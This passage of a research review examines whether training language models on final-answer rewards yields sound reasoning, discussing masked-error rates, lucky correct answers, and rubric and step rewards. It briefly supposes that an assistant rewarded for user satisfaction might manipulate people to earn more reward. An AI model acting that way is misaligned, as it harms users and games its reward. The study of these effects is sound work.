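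unsound attempts: −c(α − g) ÷ σ

With c = 0.3, α = 1 and g = 0.2, the values before division are the +0.56 and −0.24 from the example. The theorem's main assumption is that α is greater than g, which makes the first push positive and the second negative. The theorem also requires many attempts per problem and a mix of right and wrong answers. Wen's team conclude that training steadily makes sound reasoning more common. They acknowledge that α may not always exceed g, because a model can start with a bias that happens to give the right answer, and training could then strengthen that bias.

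Even when α is greater than g, the conclusion doesn't always follow. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) gives a small counterexample. The input is 1 or 2, with equal chances, and the model writes two digits. The correct procedure is to write "1, 1", which the program always accepts. The program also accepts "2, 2" if the input was 1, and rejects everything else.

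Suppose the model initially writes 1 at each position 20% of the time. Then 4% of its attempts are "1, 1", all of which succeed, and 64% are "2, 2", half of which succeed. Among the successes, "2, 2" outnumbers "1, 1" by eight to one. Training on the successes therefore makes 1 rarer at both positions, until the model always writes "2, 2", which is right half the time. The paper proves that this happens whenever the starting chance of writing 1 is below one third. Above one third, the model learns the correct procedure.

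The trap exists because this model chooses each digit independently, so it can't learn "1, 1" as a unit. A real language model bases each step on the earlier ones, which should make such traps less common. The example still shows why the starting model matters, since a correct step earns no extra reward if the model usually follows it with a mistake.

Barzilai and colleagues also prove that if every correct step raises the chance of final success by at least a fixed proportion, training finds the correct chain of steps, and the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the chain's length. They think most reasoning problems meet this condition. An exception is a puzzle in which the model must learn which of 20 numbers, each +1 or −1, to multiply together. Any wrong selection gives the right product half the time, however close it is to the correct one. For a model that starts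 by selecting at random, one correct choice improves the odds of success by only about two parts in a million.

### The first controlled comparison

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model in several ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For each version, people reviewed 200 solutions with correct answers and marked any wrong steps.

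Some versions started from a model that had only seen five worked examples in its prompt. Others started from one that had trained on thousands of solutions written by people. Most then went through reinforcement learning, with one of three rewards:

- whether the final answer was right
- the score of an *outcome-trained* reward model, which had learned to predict from the steps whether the final answer would be right
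- the score of a *step-trained* reward model, which had learned from people's verdicts on individual steps

In the table, each version made 96 attempts at a problem and a reward model helped to select the one that counted.

| Starting point | Reward in training | Wrong answers | Masked-error rate | Range between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
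| Five examples | Outcome-trained model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Human solutions | No reinforcement learning | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Human solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained model | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

The paper's summary compares 12.4%, described as the best result for training directly on answers, with 3.8% for step feedback. But the model in the fourth row was also trained directly on answers, and its rate was 3.7%. The 12.4% applies only to the model that never trained on human solutions. In one problem given to that model, a man uses 6 face masks a day and the question asks about two days. The model wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

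The raters also disagreed a lot. The low end of each range counts a solution as flawed only if both raters marked an error, and the high end counts it if either did. At the low end, the first row has a slightly lower error rate (2.1%) than the second (2.6%), so the whole improvement from 12.4% to 5.5% comes from solutions that only one rater considered flawed. The last three rows differ by at most one solution in 200.

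Uesato and colleagues conclude that a low rate of reasoning errors requires step feedback or a reward model that imitates it. Their outcome-trained reward model seems to have imitated step feedback without any step labels. Its predictions matched human judgments of individual steps 85% of the time, but matched the final outcome, which it was trained to predict, only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

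None of this establishes that training on answers made the reasoning worse. The study doesn't report a masked-error rate for the five-example model before reinforcement learning, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the 12.4%. The closest before-and-after comparison is for the model trained on human solutions, with a majority vote instead of a reward model choosing the answer. Training on answers lowered that model's share of wrong answers from 22.3% to 20.2%. Its masked-error rate went from 11.4% to 12.1%, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

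Grade-school mathematics is also a favourable setting for outcome rewards, since a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato's team expect outcome rewards to improve the reasoning process less in other domains. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction, for instance, might earn more reward by manipulating people.

### Does reasoning improve during training?

Wen and colleagues compared a much newer pair of models, Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which is the same model after reinforcement learning on final answers. With enough attempts per problem, the original model matched or overtook the trained one on pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt gets the right answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* had found the same pattern and inferred that such training only makes existing abilities easier to draw out.

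Wen's team argue that lucky answers inflate the original model's score. In one example, the model treated a rhombus as a square and still got the correct answer, 480. In another, it set up a volume calculation with the wrong formula, wrote "after calculating the values" without calculating any, and gave the correct answer, 104.

CoT-Pass@K, their stricter score, is meant to filter these out. If D of G attempts have both a right answer and sound reasoning, the chance that a random selection of K attempts includes at least one of them is:

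CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K of the other G − D attempts) ÷ (ways to choose K of all G attempts)

Suppose 4 of 10 attempts have the right answer but only one of those has sound reasoning. With K = 5, ordinary pass@k is 98% and CoT-Pass@K is 50%.

The trained model scored clearly higher than the original on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every K up to 1,024. The difference was largest on AIME 2025, which was released after the original model's training data cutoff. Training made little difference on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. The training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers, so the benefit may not carry over to other subjects.

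These results rely on an 8-billion-parameter model to check the reasoning, and its mistakes alone could produce a gap between the trained and original models. Suppose that on one problem the trained model gets 400 of 1,024 answers right and the original gets 20 right, and that both use flawed reasoning every time. A checker that wrongly approves 1% of flawed solutions would credit the trained model with at least one sound solution 98% of the time, and the original only 18% of the time.

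Wen's team ran the checker three times on each solution and also reported scores that required all three approvals. The trained model still scored highly. Requiring three approvals guards against random mistakes, but not against a flaw that the checker misses every time. Taşaltı and colleagues' test with altered numbers suggests that such consistent misses are common. Wen's team also read some of the hardest cases themselves, which supports the individual examples more than it supports the measured size of the gap.

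Their other experiment is less exposed to this problem because it measures the share of correct answers that have sound reasoning, so extra attempts don't give the checker extra chances to be wrong. They repeated the training on about 17,000 problems and tracked this share, which rose from the start and kept rising. The masked-error rate therefore fell, at least by this checker's standard.

The fall was slow. On hard problems, the share of right answers grew faster than the share of those right answers that had sound reasoning. After 180 steps of training, the model answered most easy problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of the solutions still contained flaws. As in the second row of the invented example, the reward can no longer separate good reasoning from bad on these problems.

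### When the answer doesn't depend on the written steps

The theorem applies only if sound traces succeed more often than unsound ones. If a model settles on its answer before it writes the reasoning, a wrong step doesn't make the answer less likely to be correct, so α and g are about equal and the reward favors neither sound nor unsound steps.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for this in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. They used two measures:

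- **Importance:** They cut the reasoning short at each point and checked how likely the model already was to give its final answer. If the answer is just as likely with almost no reasoning, the rest made no difference.
- **Sufficiency:** They deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. Reasoning passes if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times.

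After training on outcomes, importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In one task, the model had to apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers. Its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this worked about as well as training it with reasoning. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points.

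The study doesn't measure whether the steps were correct, so it gives no masked-error rate, but it identifies tasks where there is little reason to expect outcome training to lower that rate. The problem also seems fairly easy to reduce. On eight of the worst tasks, the researchers first trained the model on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model. After the same reinforcement learning, its reasoning was sufficient about 65% of the time, compared with less than 10% without the worked solutions.

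*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that, in arithmetic, training on outcomes changes which outputs a model tends to produce but leaves its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged. This is compatible with a falling masked-error rate, since a model can produce sound solutions more often without getting better at recognising flawed ones.

### Rewarding the steps as well

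Reward models improved when their training also rewarded good reasons, and two experiments tried something similar on question-answering models. Both experiments compare outcome training with an alternative, so they can show that the alternative leaves fewer reasoning errors hidden behind correct answers, but they can't show that outcome training added any of these errors.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same set of about 9,000 problems. One copy received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how well its solution met a rubric for that problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, and a small reward model trained on Gemini's scores graded the solutions.

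| AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts per problem | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, counting only the answer | 58% | 84% |
| Solved, with reasoning that Gemini approved | 27% | 63% |
| Difference | 31 points | 21 points |

The rubric reward improved both scores, and the verified one more. But a problem counts if just one of 1,024 attempts produces an approved solution, so the human labels are more useful for judging a typical correct answer. People reviewed correct answers from both copies on four benchmarks and found flaws in 152 of 403 with the answer reward (38%) and 153 of 457 with the rubric reward (33%). Even if every solution were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of 2.

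The rubric reward produced about 50 more sound solutions and barely changed the number of flawed ones. It also seems to have made the flaws less serious. By Gemini's count, cases where the correct result appears after work that doesn't lead to it fell from 175 to 50, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The paper attributes the rise to longer solutions with more checks, which create more opportunities for error. The count excludes flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks on the rubric.

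Gemini doesn't seem to have favoured the rubric-trained copy, although it both wrote the rubrics and judged the solutions. Gemini rejected 17% of that copy's sound solutions and 16% of the other copy's. The small reward model is more of a concern, since about 18% of the solutions it scored as perfect were flawed.

Kim and colleagues compared ways of choosing training examples for PRO-Step, their search agent. From each point in a search, the agent tried several possible next steps and followed them to an answer. The researchers then paired a better step with a worse one and trained the agent to prefer the better one. The outcome-only version ranked steps by the quality of the answers that followed. The full version added 0.3 to a step's value if a step-scoring model approved it.

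Ranking by outcome alone put flawed but successful traces on the preferred side 19.8% of the time, compared with 10.7% when the ranking also used step scores. Step scores didn't eliminate these cases because a flawed step can still rank above an approved one if it leads to much better answers. For example, a flawed step worth 0.9 ranks above an approved step worth 0.8 (0.5 + 0.3).

The two versions used the same search trees and training settings, so the difference in how they ranked steps probably explains why only 26.8% of the full version's correct answers came after a flawed step, compared with 40.3% of the other version's. The average share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 32.7% to 34.5% across five benchmarks.

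The gain in accuracy is sensitive to the size of the bonus. When Kim's team raised the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5, exact matches dropped to 31.4%, below the outcome-only version, and with a bonus of 1.0 they were 33.4%. The fall in flawed steps is larger, but it depends on QwQ-32B, which supplied both the training labels and the verdicts. The researchers checked 50 traces and agreed with 84% of QwQ-32B's step labels.
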